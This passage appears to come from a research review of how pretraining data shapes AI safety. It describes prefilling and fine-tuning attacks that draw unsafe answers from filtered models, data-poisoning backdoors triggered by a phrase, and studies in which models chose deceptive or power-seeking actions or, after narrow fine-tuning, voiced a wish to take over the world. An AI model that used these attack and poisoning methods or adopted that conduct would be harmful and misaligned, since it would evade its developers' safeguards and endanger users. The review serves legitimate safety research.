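The model in the top row had never trained on an unsafe statement, yet it gave correct unsafe answers to nearly a third of the questions under prefilling. Guessing can't explain this, because a typical outcome has about 13 single compounds that cause it. Even if all of them counted as correct, a compound picked at random would be right about 0.1% of the time. Leaked text is also an unlikely explanation, because the program that wrote the corpus could identify which statements were unsafe. The model must have learned most of these answers from warnings, by reversing them to name a compound that causes a given outcome.

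Rewriting did worse than deletion. If the rewritten statements still named the compound, the model trained on the dangerous link in the order an attacker needs, even though the statements also expressed disapproval.

The stricter filter worked, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Much of that fall comes from questions about whether a compound does something dangerous, which this model had no way of learning and which are scored together with questions about safe outcomes. If the questions about danger made up a third of the test, a model that missed all of them and did as well as before on the rest would lose a third of its score. The actual loss was a little over a quarter of the score, so the model probably lost little besides its ability to warn people.

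These results are evidence against filters that remove harmful statements but keep the underlying facts, not against removing a whole domain. SafeLM's scorers kept safe discussions of dangerous subjects, as the ordinary filter did in MedSafetyWorld. The biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues is more like MedSafetyWorld's strict filter, because it removed papers on a subject even when they contained nothing harmful.

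### What the refusal training covered

After pretraining, Li and colleagues taught every model to answer harmless questions and refuse unsafe ones. The fine-tuning data paired every unsafe question, such as a request for two compounds that would cause a given harm, with a refusal. The model with the ordinary filter therefore belongs in the grid cell where pretraining withholds unsafe statements but safety training covers them. The test used held-back questions, but because the fine-tuning data phrased each link in up to ten ways, some of them may have been rewordings of questions the model had already been trained to refuse.

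The experiment therefore leaves open whether refusals would extend to a new kind of harm. It does show that a model can learn to refuse a question it can still answer, and that a simple attack can make it answer. In Rathi and Radford's experiment with medicine, by contrast, the models had no useful answer to give.

### Training a model to judge its own text

The reflections come from a method that Li and colleagues call Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split each pretraining document into segments of a few hundred tokens. A small classifier labels each segment "safe" or "unsafe" and adds the kind of harm to unsafe labels. A program then inserts the label directly after the segment. The model learns to predict these labels along with the rest of the text, so it learns to generate a label for the preceding text at regular intervals.

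Post-training uses the same format. The sample answers open with a verdict and give another after every passage. The model then writes verdicts in its own answers too, and a verdict of "unsafe" ends the answer. In one test, someone asked how to break into a car, and the researchers supplied the opening of a helpful reply. The model continued with a garbled sentence about making a wedge, then labelled the text an illegal act and stopped.

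Unlike SafeLM's harmfulness tags, reflections always follow the text they judge and need only ordinary decoding. They also have to be frequent. In a test on 360-million-parameter models, prefilling attacks succeeded 21% of the time with a reflection every 100 words and 39% of the time with one every 300 words.

In MedSafetyWorld, the model with reflections scored 75.0% on ordinary questions, so the added safety didn't make it less useful. It had trained on the same facts as the model with the ordinary filter, including the warnings, so it could presumably work out the same unsafe answers, but it usually stopped before giving them.

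### Reflections in ordinary text

Li and colleagues then tried the method on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and compared them with an ordinary model and SafeLM. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, as judged by another language model. The last column shows a variant whose reflections each also contain a short hint about the next segment.

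| Attack | Ordinary pretraining | SafeLM | Reflections with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | 64.2% | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| Optimized added text, DirectHarm4 requests | 21.2% | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| Optimized added text, AdvBench requests | 35.7% | 23.6% | 1.1% |

The variant with plain reflections also resisted these attacks better than the other two models. The variant with hints averaged 48.8% on six tests of general knowledge and common sense, about the same as the ordinary model's 47.6%. SafeLM averaged 51.9% on those tests but followed precise instructions about half as well as the others. It evidently differs from them in more than its safety measures, so it is a less controlled comparison than the ordinary model.

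To find out what pretraining contributed, the researchers also trained a model with reflections only in post-training. It recognized 80% of unsafe responses, while the model with reflections in both stages recognized 91% but also raised slightly more false alarms. Neither model got much worse after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Fine-tuning on harmful answers quickly stopped the model with reflections only in post-training from reflecting, but it did not do this to the other model.

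That last result depends on who controls the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues assumed that a company keeps the model on its own servers and fine-tunes it for customers. The company can mix about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data. It can also start every reply with a marker that prompts the model to give a verdict first. With both measures, the attack success rate was 0% after fine-tuning on the mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on the harmful answers. The rates for the ordinary model and SafeLM both exceeded 75% after fine-tuning on the harmful answers, even with their own post-training examples mixed in.

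Someone who downloads the model can leave both measures out. Without them, attack success rose to 20.75% after fine-tuning on the mathematics and 79.5% after fine-tuning on the harmful answers, which is no better than ordinary pretraining. Adding hints to the reflections didn't solve the problem either. The biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues was much more resistant to fine-tuning, because an attacker had to supply missing knowledge instead of undoing a learned behavior.

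These tests measure willingness more than ability. In one successful attack on a fine-tuned model with reflections, the model's instructions for making a computer virus included "write a programming language". MedSafetyWorld would have counted such a poor answer as a failure. The results on ordinary text show that reflections make a small model stop more often, but they can't show that the model had inferred anything dangerous from safe text.

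### Combining two steps

The main version of MedSafetyWorld tests whether a model can reverse a single link. A *two-hop* version comes closer to testing whether it can combine facts. In this version, each compound causes a change in the body, such as a faster heart rate, and two such changes together produce an outcome. To name the compounds behind an unsafe outcome, the model has to work back from the outcome to the two changes, and then from each change to a compound. As Li and colleagues describe the corpus, it contains both backward steps, even for unsafe outcomes, but no statement that goes all the way from an unsafe outcome back to the compounds.

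A filter that looked only for complete recipes would pass every one of those steps, so results for filtering would be most useful here. The researchers tested reflections in the two-hop world but give no figures there for filtering or rewriting. They also left out the fine-tuning attack because they found this version too unstable. The measured failure of filtering therefore concerns inversion. The evidence that models also assemble unsafe answers from several facts comes more from experiments like the one with hidden cities.

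### From invented drugs to real procedures

Li and colleagues built an invented world because they knew of no dataset that combined a clear definition of safety with a need for reasoning. An invented world also avoids a problem with filtered web pages, where nobody can be sure whether a model inferred a harmful answer or read it on a page the filter missed. The researchers argue that developers can't easily anticipate what a model will infer from harmless text. Developers can still train the model to check its own answers without knowing which inferences to block.

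They regard SafeLM's results as consistent with their findings because the model gave harmful answers under attack despite training on filtered and rewritten text. This is weak support, since SafeLM's corpus included long discussions of malware and fraud, and its scorers probably missed some harmful pages. The model could have learned what it needed for those answers from that text without inferring much.

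The invented world also makes inversion unusually easy. The program phrased each link between one compound and an outcome in 1,400 different ways, and it wrote about three reversed statements about safe outcomes for every ten forward ones. The model therefore had a lot of practice going from an outcome to a compound, often with the same compounds that also cause harm. Other sentences in the corpus mention a compound and its outcome together in some other form, and the published description doesn't limit these to safe outcomes. If some of them put the outcome first, the model had less inverting to do. A useful control would be a corpus without any reversed statements. If the reversal curse holds, attack success should then fall sharply. A real corpus would always contain some reversed statements, but it might mention a given side effect on only a handful of pages.

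Refusing is harder in MedSafetyWorld than in reality. The program chose the unsafe outcomes at random, so "increased glucose regulation" can count as a harm. A model can't tell from the words which outcomes are dangerous and has to learn each one. In reality, a model can use what it knows about heart failure to recognize a harmful question that it has never practised refusing. Some attacks in MedSafetyWorld may therefore have succeeded because the model had no good way to generalize its refusals.

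The size of the answer is probably the largest difference. In MedSafetyWorld a dangerous answer is the name of one or two compounds. Some real questions are like this, such as which common medicine is deadly in a large dose, and for those the result may carry over fairly directly. Someone who wants to culture a dangerous virus needs a long series of correct steps. Suppose that a filter has removed ten essential facts and the model can infer each one independently with a probability of 56%, the success rate in the experiment with hidden cities. It would get all ten right about 0.3% of the time:

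$$0.56^{10} \approx 0.003$$

If the model got each fact right 90% of the time, it would succeed about 35% of the time, so the protection depends heavily on how good models become at this kind of inference. The calculation also leaves out the user, who might already know some of the steps or be able to check them. But even a complete set of facts may not be enough, because laboratory work takes practical skill, such as noticing that a culture has gone wrong and knowing what to try next, and much of that is hard to learn from text.

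In a real domain, biology, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did not do clearly better than chance on the cloze questions. This is some evidence that they could not readily rebuild dual-use biology from the general biology left in their corpus. But the unfiltered model didn't know much either, so we can infer little from the test about what a much more capable model could piece together.

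Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of safeguards for models that anyone can download, list as an unsolved problem whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that a filter has approved. They read the existing studies as showing that filtering out a whole field of science protects a model more durably than filtering out a niche topic within it. That fits the results in MedSafetyWorld, where only the filter that also removed the warnings took the ability away. Broad filtering will be harder to apply in a field like computer security, which they give as an example of harmful and beneficial abilities that are closely intertwined. The same description of a software flaw can help a defender repair it or an attacker exploit it, so a filter strict enough to keep a model from learning the attack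 would also keep it from learning much of the defense.

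## Whether good conduct carries over to situations left out of training

Developers want models to refuse harmful requests. They also want a model working on its own to report its mistakes and to let people retrain it or shut it down, even in situations missing from its training data. Before post-training teaches any of this, the model has already trained on a lot of text about AI systems, from science fiction to research papers on how they might deceive people. Tice and colleagues tested whether that text affects how a model behaves.

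### Self-fulfilling misalignment

If most AI systems in the corpus turn on their makers, a pretrained model may predict that an AI system described in a prompt will do the same. Once a developer has made the model into an AI assistant, its predictions about AI systems become its own behavior. Tice and colleagues call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. They use *alignment prior* for the tendencies a model has when post-training begins, meaning the mix of good and bad behavior it draws on when a prompt gives it a particular role.

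The researchers compared four models. The unfiltered one reused a checkpoint from O'Brien and colleagues' biology study, with new midtraining. The filtered model's training data excluded any document that matched a blocklist. The blocklist covered documents that named an AI company, an AI safety organization or a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, and those that used a term like "LLM" or combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "kills". The researchers tuned the list on 529 labeled documents, of which 230 showed misaligned AI or some other conflict between humans and a nonhuman intelligence. They wanted to catch all 230 while flagging less than a tenth of the pretraining data, and accepted many false positives. One discarded page is mostly a podcast host's advertisement for a networking course, followed by a guest's remark that humans would always be at war with an equally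 intelligent species.

The other two models were trained on the full corpus plus 5.5 billion extra tokens each. Language models wrote this extra text as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and stories. In each document, an AI system faces a dilemma and chooses one of two actions, with an explanation of why it rejected the other. The AI systems choose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

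### Matched and withheld questions

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the test scenarios from blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety, and another 1,503 from a textbook on the subject. The researchers based the added training documents only on the first set, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario, and withheld the textbook scenarios from the training text. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

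| Pretraining text | Matched questions | Withheld questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Aligned examples lowered the rate by 34 points on the withheld questions and 36 points on the matched ones, so the model had done more than memorize the right action for each scenario in its training documents.

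The withheld set is fairly similar to the matched one, however. The researchers kept the textbook questions out of the added documents but did not remove their subject from pretraining. Only the filtered model lost most of the ordinary web text about AI. Both sets deal with the same concerns, such as deception and power-seeking, and the added documents cover 2,671 scenarios, so many of the withheld questions probably closely resembled something in the training text. Claude also wrote both sets, so the right answers may share a style. In the published examples, the aligned option often includes a drawback, with wording like "even though this might", and a model could score well by choosing whichever option gives something up. A harder test would leave out a whole theme, for example by deleting every added document about shutdown and then asking only about shutdown.

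Another of their experiments suggests that the benefit doesn't generalize very far. They replaced the targeted documents in midtraining with about 880 million tokens of fiction with good AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories helped much less. Tice and colleagues think the main reason may be that the targeted documents resemble the test. They also suggest that many of the stories' tokens go to plot, or that a model of this size can't generalize from kindness in everyday settings to restraint in high-stakes ones.

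Misaligned examples spread over the whole of pretraining appear to have had little effect, and none on the withheld questions. When the researchers added such documents only in midtraining, misaligned choices rose to 67% on matched questions and 60% on withheld ones, so bad examples can carry over too. Oddly, these documents had more effect, though there were only a tenth as many. In the model trained on misaligned examples throughout, the rate of misaligned choices fell early in midtraining, while it was still training on such examples, and the researchers have no explanation.

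### What a choice between two answers can show

Each question appeared with its answers in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. The unfiltered model scored close to that, at 45%, and had the strongest bias of the four models towards one answer position. Its score may partly reflect trouble telling the options apart, in which case it overstates how much ordinary web text pushes a model towards bad conduct.

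The filtered model's lower score is also hard to interpret as a sign of good character. On a personality test with questions about manipulation and cruelty, it gave more bad answers than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor grasp of how an AI system should behave, which moved its answers towards chance. Filtering may have another drawback that neither test would detect. The filter removed much of what people have written about whether an AI system's actions are good or bad, so if the model stumbled on a way to cheat during later training, it would have less basis for recognizing the behavior as cheating.

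The questions are easy for a capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when the researchers told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the two options differ as intended, but it also means a model can score well just by knowing which answer people approve of. The small models never had to carry out a plan or resist a real opportunity, and Tice and colleagues accept that they measured propensities in simplified form. If the main danger is a system that behaves well until it has a real chance to gain power, a model could get every question right and still be dangerous.

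### After post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training. The researchers tested them again, with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. With that prompt, the model with aligned examples chose the misaligned action on 9% of matched questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. On withheld questions, the figures were 7% and 31%.

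Additional models received the aligned documents only late in training. Some got about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, and others got the same amount in a short run of one billion tokens after midtraining. The table shows misaligned choices on the matched questions.

| When the model received aligned documents | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
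|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Extra run after midtraining | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Midtraining alone gave about four-fifths of the benefit of adding documents throughout when the system prompt was used, but only about half without it. The extra run did nearly as well as the full treatment in both cases, with about a tenth of the synthetic text. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the documents' content rather than early exposure to them, unlike in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, where late feedback worked clearly worse. But each row describes one training run, and there is no obvious reason a slightly later start should beat midtraining, so the differences among the last three rows may be partly chance.

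Post-training also changed how the models ranked. The model trained on misaligned examples throughout ended at 21% with the system prompt, well below the unfiltered model. Models trained on those examples only late stayed above 40%. Tice and colleagues compare the 21% result with the 4chan experiment, in which early exposure to toxic text made toxicity easier to suppress later.

The comparison doesn't show that this kind of conduct is better taught in pretraining than in post-training, because the post-training safety data mostly covered other problems. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size that the researchers tested for reference, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the same system prompt. Its training differed in many other ways, but the result shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can choose the misaligned action this rarely without the added documents. The documents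 also modestly reduced general ability. Average scores on seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the model received the documents throughout, and to 47% when it received them late.

The improvement persisted after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 1.86 million harmless conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the rates stayed near their post-training levels.

### Rules that fine-tuning left out

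Developers who add such documents hope the model will apply them to cases that post-training never demonstrates. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented setting where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The study did not pretrain its models from scratch, but because the setting is fictional, the original corpora can't have contained its rules.

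The researchers wrote a charter of seven rules and trained existing base models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that required only five of the rules, and tested them on the other two. GLM-4.5-Air, their largest model, followed the two missing rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model trained on unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two rules with general descriptions of models obeying them. This may help explain why Tice and colleagues' documents worked so well, since each one showed an AI system making the kind of choice that the test covered.

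The effect was also easy to override. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example fitted both the charter and a simple policy of choosing the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time. After Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favor the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the altered model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for following rules over profit about as often as before. A questionnaire about its values would have missed the change in its conduct, which is a reason for caution about any result based on multiple-choice answers.

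Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Baines and colleagues found that, in a 26-billion-parameter model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points over the control when fine-tuning used worked examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

### Emergent misalignment

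Bad conduct can carry over more readily than good. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful behavior also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recounts the first demonstration, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked about other topics, the model expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world.

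Tice and colleagues hoped that a better alignment prior would make a model less likely to become misaligned on other subjects after fine-tuning on bad advice. They fine-tuned all four of their main models on three sets of bad advice, covering medicine, personal finance and extreme sports. Each set paired innocent questions with plausible but harmful answers. The models then answered open questions on other subjects, and GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold excluded nonsense.

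All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each kind of bad advice, and no pretraining corpus gave consistently better results than the others. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model trained on aligned examples and then fine-tuned on bad financial advice recommended "absolute censorship". The fine-tuned models also chose the misaligned action much more often in the original scenarios, which the aligned documents had covered in most detail.

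The aligned documents gave the model good habits that lasted through harmless fine-tuning, but these habits did not keep harmful advice about money from spreading to politics. The amount of fine-tuning may matter. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, so stopping early can avoid the problem. The four corpora might therefore affect how quickly each model becomes broadly misaligned rather than whether it does.

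All of these 6.9-billion-parameter models were susceptible, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly the largest. The bad-advice data may be better at producing the effect than some other data.

### An artificial language with two domains left out

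In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) generated their whole corpus, as the designers of MedSafetyWorld did. They wanted to find out whether misalignment follows a prompt's *domain*, meaning its topic, or its *task*, meaning what the model has to do. Medical advice shares a task with financial advice and a domain with a summary of a medical article.

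The artificial language is built from hidden units that represent ideas. A small grammar for each idea can express it in several ways, each a string of two to five tokens. A domain is a set of 16 ideas, with rules for which idea may follow which. A prompt is a task label followed by a sequence of three to six ideas from one domain. The answer is one or more of those ideas, and the task determines which.

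Every task has two valid answers. In one task, they are the first and last ideas in the prompt. If the ideas were a fever, a cough and a rash, in that order, the valid answers would be the fever and the rash. The researchers labeled the last idea aligned and the first misaligned. These labels are arbitrary, and nothing in the language is harmful.

The researchers trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture in three phases. Pretraining used both the aligned and misaligned answers to every task. Alignment training then used only the aligned answers, across every combination of domain and task included in pretraining. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on at most 160 misaligned answers from a single combination.

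Askin and colleagues built two versions, which they call worlds. World 1 has five domains and six tasks, and all 30 combinations appear in training. World 2 has ten domains and twelve tasks. Two of its domains are absent from all three phases, which leaves 96 combinations for training and 24 for testing only.

### How far each kind of behavior spread

In one World 1 experiment, the researchers taught the model to give misaligned answers in one domain, on a task about whether ideas repeat. They then measured how much more often it gave misaligned answers across all five domains.

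| Task in the test | Increase in misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Same task: an idea that appears once, or one that repeats | 84 to 93 points |
| Most frequent or least frequent idea | 59 to 78 points |
| Last or first idea | 28 to 39 points |
| Two tasks with more than one idea in the answer | 11 to 21 points |
| Majority or minority idea | About 0 |

How misaligned the model became depended heavily on the task and hardly at all on the domain. On the task it had practised, it became almost as misaligned in a domain that shared very little with the training domain as in the training domain itself. The researchers found a similar pattern in real language when they fine-tuned open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice, tutoring, criticism or summaries. Judged by these results, Tice and colleagues set their models a hard test, because all three of their harmful datasets consisted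 of advice, and some of the open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, also asked for advice.

In World 2, misaligned answers to the last-or-first task rose by 21 to 37 points even in the two domains that the model had never trained on. The average rise across all ten domains was 37 points.

Alignment training also carried over at least partly to those two domains. The published ranges imply that, before the misaligned fine-tuning, the model gave the misaligned answer to this task in those domains between 14% and 43% of the time. Pretraining had used the two answers equally often, so we would expect about 50% if alignment training had not carried over.

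Good behavior spread most widely when the researchers used it to repair real-language models that bad data had misaligned. They fine-tuned these models on good answers from a single combination, such as tutoring about sports. Nearly every combination brought misaligned replies close to zero, whichever bad data had caused them. Companies had already given these models extensive safety training, so the fine-tuning probably restored behavior they had learned earlier instead of teaching them something new. The repair may also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data after harmful data can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training examples.

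### The effect of pretraining composition

Askin and colleagues also varied how much misaligned behavior the corpus contained. They pretrained four World 2 models on data in which misaligned answers made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples. The 100% model was not trained on the aligned answers until alignment training. All four models received the same alignment training and the same brief misaligned fine-tuning.

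For the easiest task, the rate of misaligned answers outside the fine-tuned combination stayed between 15% and 18% whatever the pretraining mix. For the hardest task, it rose from about 7% to 15% as the misaligned share of pretraining grew. A higher rate within the fine-tuned combination does not account for this rise, because the rate outside also grew from 20% to 37% of the rate within.

Askin and colleagues suggest that when a task is hard to learn, a model relies on misaligned answers it saw in pretraining to spread such answers later. A simpler explanation may be that some of the rise in misaligned answers was present before fine-tuning, which could happen if alignment training removed fewer of them from the models that had trained on more. For this experiment, they describe measuring the share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning, whereas elsewhere they subtract the share before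 it. They also say they don't know whether the pattern would hold in real language. Tice and colleagues' four corpora showed no consistent effect on emergent misalignment, but those corpora differed in only a small part of their text.

### Whether the testbed fills the strict cell

The strictest of the four cases described at the start requires a domain that is missing from both pretraining and safety training. World 2's two left-out domains meet that condition more fully than any domain in the studies of real text. Some of the random fragments inserted between pretraining examples expressed real ideas from the language, but the researchers state that the model never encountered the left-out domains' ideas, so the fragments presumably excluded them. All the domains share a vocabulary of 512 tokens, so the model couldn't recognize a new domain by unfamiliar tokens alone. Rathi and Radford's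 models may have recognized medicine that way.

However, the behavior in the test is much simpler than safe conduct. To give the aligned answer, the model needs only a habit such as "repeat the last idea", which doesn't require understanding the domain. To decline to help with a new kind of weapon, by contrast, a model has to notice that the request is dangerous. World 2 does include tasks in which the right answer depends on which ideas appear, and Askin and colleagues expect those to carry over less well between domains that share few ideas. In the experiment that covered the left-out domains, misaligned answers to the last-or-first task spread to other tasks that depend on position or frequency, but hardly at all to the two that depend on content.

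The testbed also withheld domains but no tasks, so all twelve tasks appeared in both pretraining and alignment training. Behavior in these experiments varied much more with the task than with the domain, so generalizing to a new domain was probably easier than generalizing to a new task would have been. Developers may face the harder problem when a model that learned good conduct by answering questions starts to run a company's computers.

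## What small trained-from-scratch models can show about frontier models

Developers who read these studies will want to know whether the same corpus changes would work in a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. The argument that they would assumes that the effect is real in small models, that it keeps its direction as models grow, and that nothing else in frontier training reverses it.

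The strongest evidence is for filtering's effect on what models know. O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Chen and colleagues used different filters on different subjects, and each team found that its filtered models knew less than matched unfiltered ones. The evidence for effects on behavior is weaker. Tice and colleagues, for example, trained only one model on each corpus, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs on the same corpus.

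Small models are hard to use even for testing whether filtering removes knowledge, because a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. Rathi and Radford first trained on ordinary web text, but even their models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on the medical exams, so they switched to educational web pages. Their smaller models had learned too little medicine for the exams to show whether filtering worked, so they have exam results at only one size. Their evidence about how filtering's effect changes with model size comes from how well the models predict medical text.

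### The compute gap

Researchers usually describe the scale of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, calculate it with a standard approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the model. For the biology models of O'Brien and colleagues, this gives

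$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}$$

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 22,000 times as many. Newer frontier models may well have used more. On the other hand, part of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, so the gap in pretraining alone is somewhat smaller. Most of the other studies are much further from the frontier:

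| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, invented drugs | 135 million | 2.5 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 250 million |
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million | 3.3 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 200 million |
| Li and colleagues, 4chan text | About 1 billion | Up to 25.7 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 3 million |
| Rathi and Radford, largest models | 1.8 billion | About 36 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 million |
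| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 80,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 22,000 |

*The token count for Rathi and Radford assumes 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for getting the most out of a fixed amount of compute.*

Small experiments can still be useful despite a gap of this size. If an effect changes smoothly with compute, researchers can measure it at several model sizes and extrapolate to larger ones. Among the studies that filtered out a dangerous subject or a stand-in for one, only Rathi and Radford did this systematically.

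### How filtering changed with size

Rathi and Radford trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At each size, they trained an unfiltered model and one for each method of filtering out medicine. Larger models were better at predicting medical text, with or without filtering, but the filtered models improved more slowly with size, so the gap between them and the unfiltered models widened.

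A simplified version of their calculation shows why the compute slowdown grows. Suppose the loss on medical text (how badly a model predicts it) is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and $bC^{-\beta}$ for filtered ones, where $C$ is the compute and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. Let $C_b$ be the compute that an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered model trained with $C$. Setting the two losses equal gives

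$$\frac{C}{C_b} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

The left side is the slowdown. Because $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the exponent of $C$ on the right is positive, so the slowdown rises with compute. For the largest models, it reached about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

The model with 1.8 billion parameters took roughly 4 × 10²⁰ operations to train. Dividing that by 30 leaves enough compute to train an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters on 6.6 billion tokens. Dividing it by 7,000 leaves enough for one with about 22 million parameters and 430 million tokens. The large model trained with token removal therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters.

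That tiny model is smaller than any in the range Rathi and Radford describe, which starts at 61 million parameters. They do list settings for a 13-million-parameter model, which may have supplied the missing data point. If it didn't, they had to extend the unfiltered line downwards to get the figure of 7,000, and the exact number is less certain than the rising trend.

Extending the trend to frontier models is much more speculative. The largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest, and the trend would have to hold through another increase of more than a millionfold to reach Grok 4.

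### Why a compute slowdown is not a measure of safety

The slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, but a developer needs to know what the filtered model can do. The filtered models in this experiment kept getting better at medical text as they grew. If a model with Grok 4's compute had a slowdown of 7,000, it would still predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7 × 10²² operations, about three times the compute of the biology models. With a slowdown of 30, the equivalent unfiltered model would have more than 700 times the biology models' compute. The trend implies a larger slowdown at that size, but filtered models could still become more dangerous as the slowdown grows.

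Large ratios can also reflect modest differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, a 30-fold slowdown would mean about 19% higher loss, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean about 56% higher loss.

The loss is also an average over every medical token in the test, so a model could predict most medical writing badly and still supply the few facts that someone who wants to cause harm may need. Rathi and Radford point out that loss masking intervenes directly on the loss, which gives the method an advantage in a test that measures loss. This is partly why they also gave their largest models exams and open questions.

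Their fine-tuning experiment clearly shows that higher loss on medical text doesn't necessarily make a model safer. They applied machine unlearning to an unfiltered model, which raised its loss on medical text to about three times that of the model with token removal. But when they fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the unlearned model's loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps, while the filtered models improved gradually.

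### Restoring knowledge in larger models

The fine-tuning results show the opposite trend from the slowdown curves. As models grew, an attacker needed less fine-tuning, relative to pretraining compute, to make a filtered model match an unfiltered one. This amount fell even faster for unlearning, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size.

An attack can take more compute on a larger model even if it takes a smaller share of the model's pretraining compute. Suppose a small filtered model recovers after fine-tuning with 1% of its pretraining compute, and a model with 100 times the compute recovers with 0.2%. The attacker then needs 20 times as much compute for the larger model. But if that model has ten times as many parameters, each token takes ten times as much compute to train on, so the attacker needs only twice as much medical text. If a shortage of good text is the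 main obstacle, as O'Brien and colleagues expect, the larger model is only slightly better protected.

The threshold for recovery also rises with model size. Rathi and Radford counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size, and larger unfiltered models know more medicine. An attacker with a frontier model might get what they want long before the model reaches that threshold.

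### Documents that slip through

Rathi and Radford worry that filtering could become more effective as models grow, then less effective as they grow further. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters to test this. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering.

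An experiment on a different problem, data *poisoning*, gives some idea of how few documents can matter. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents meant to make each model write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

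The study covered 72 models, with three random seeds for each combination of model size, corpus size and number of planted documents. The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest at its standard corpus size. The attack's success therefore depended much more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the corpus.

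Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they varied the amount of clean data widely.

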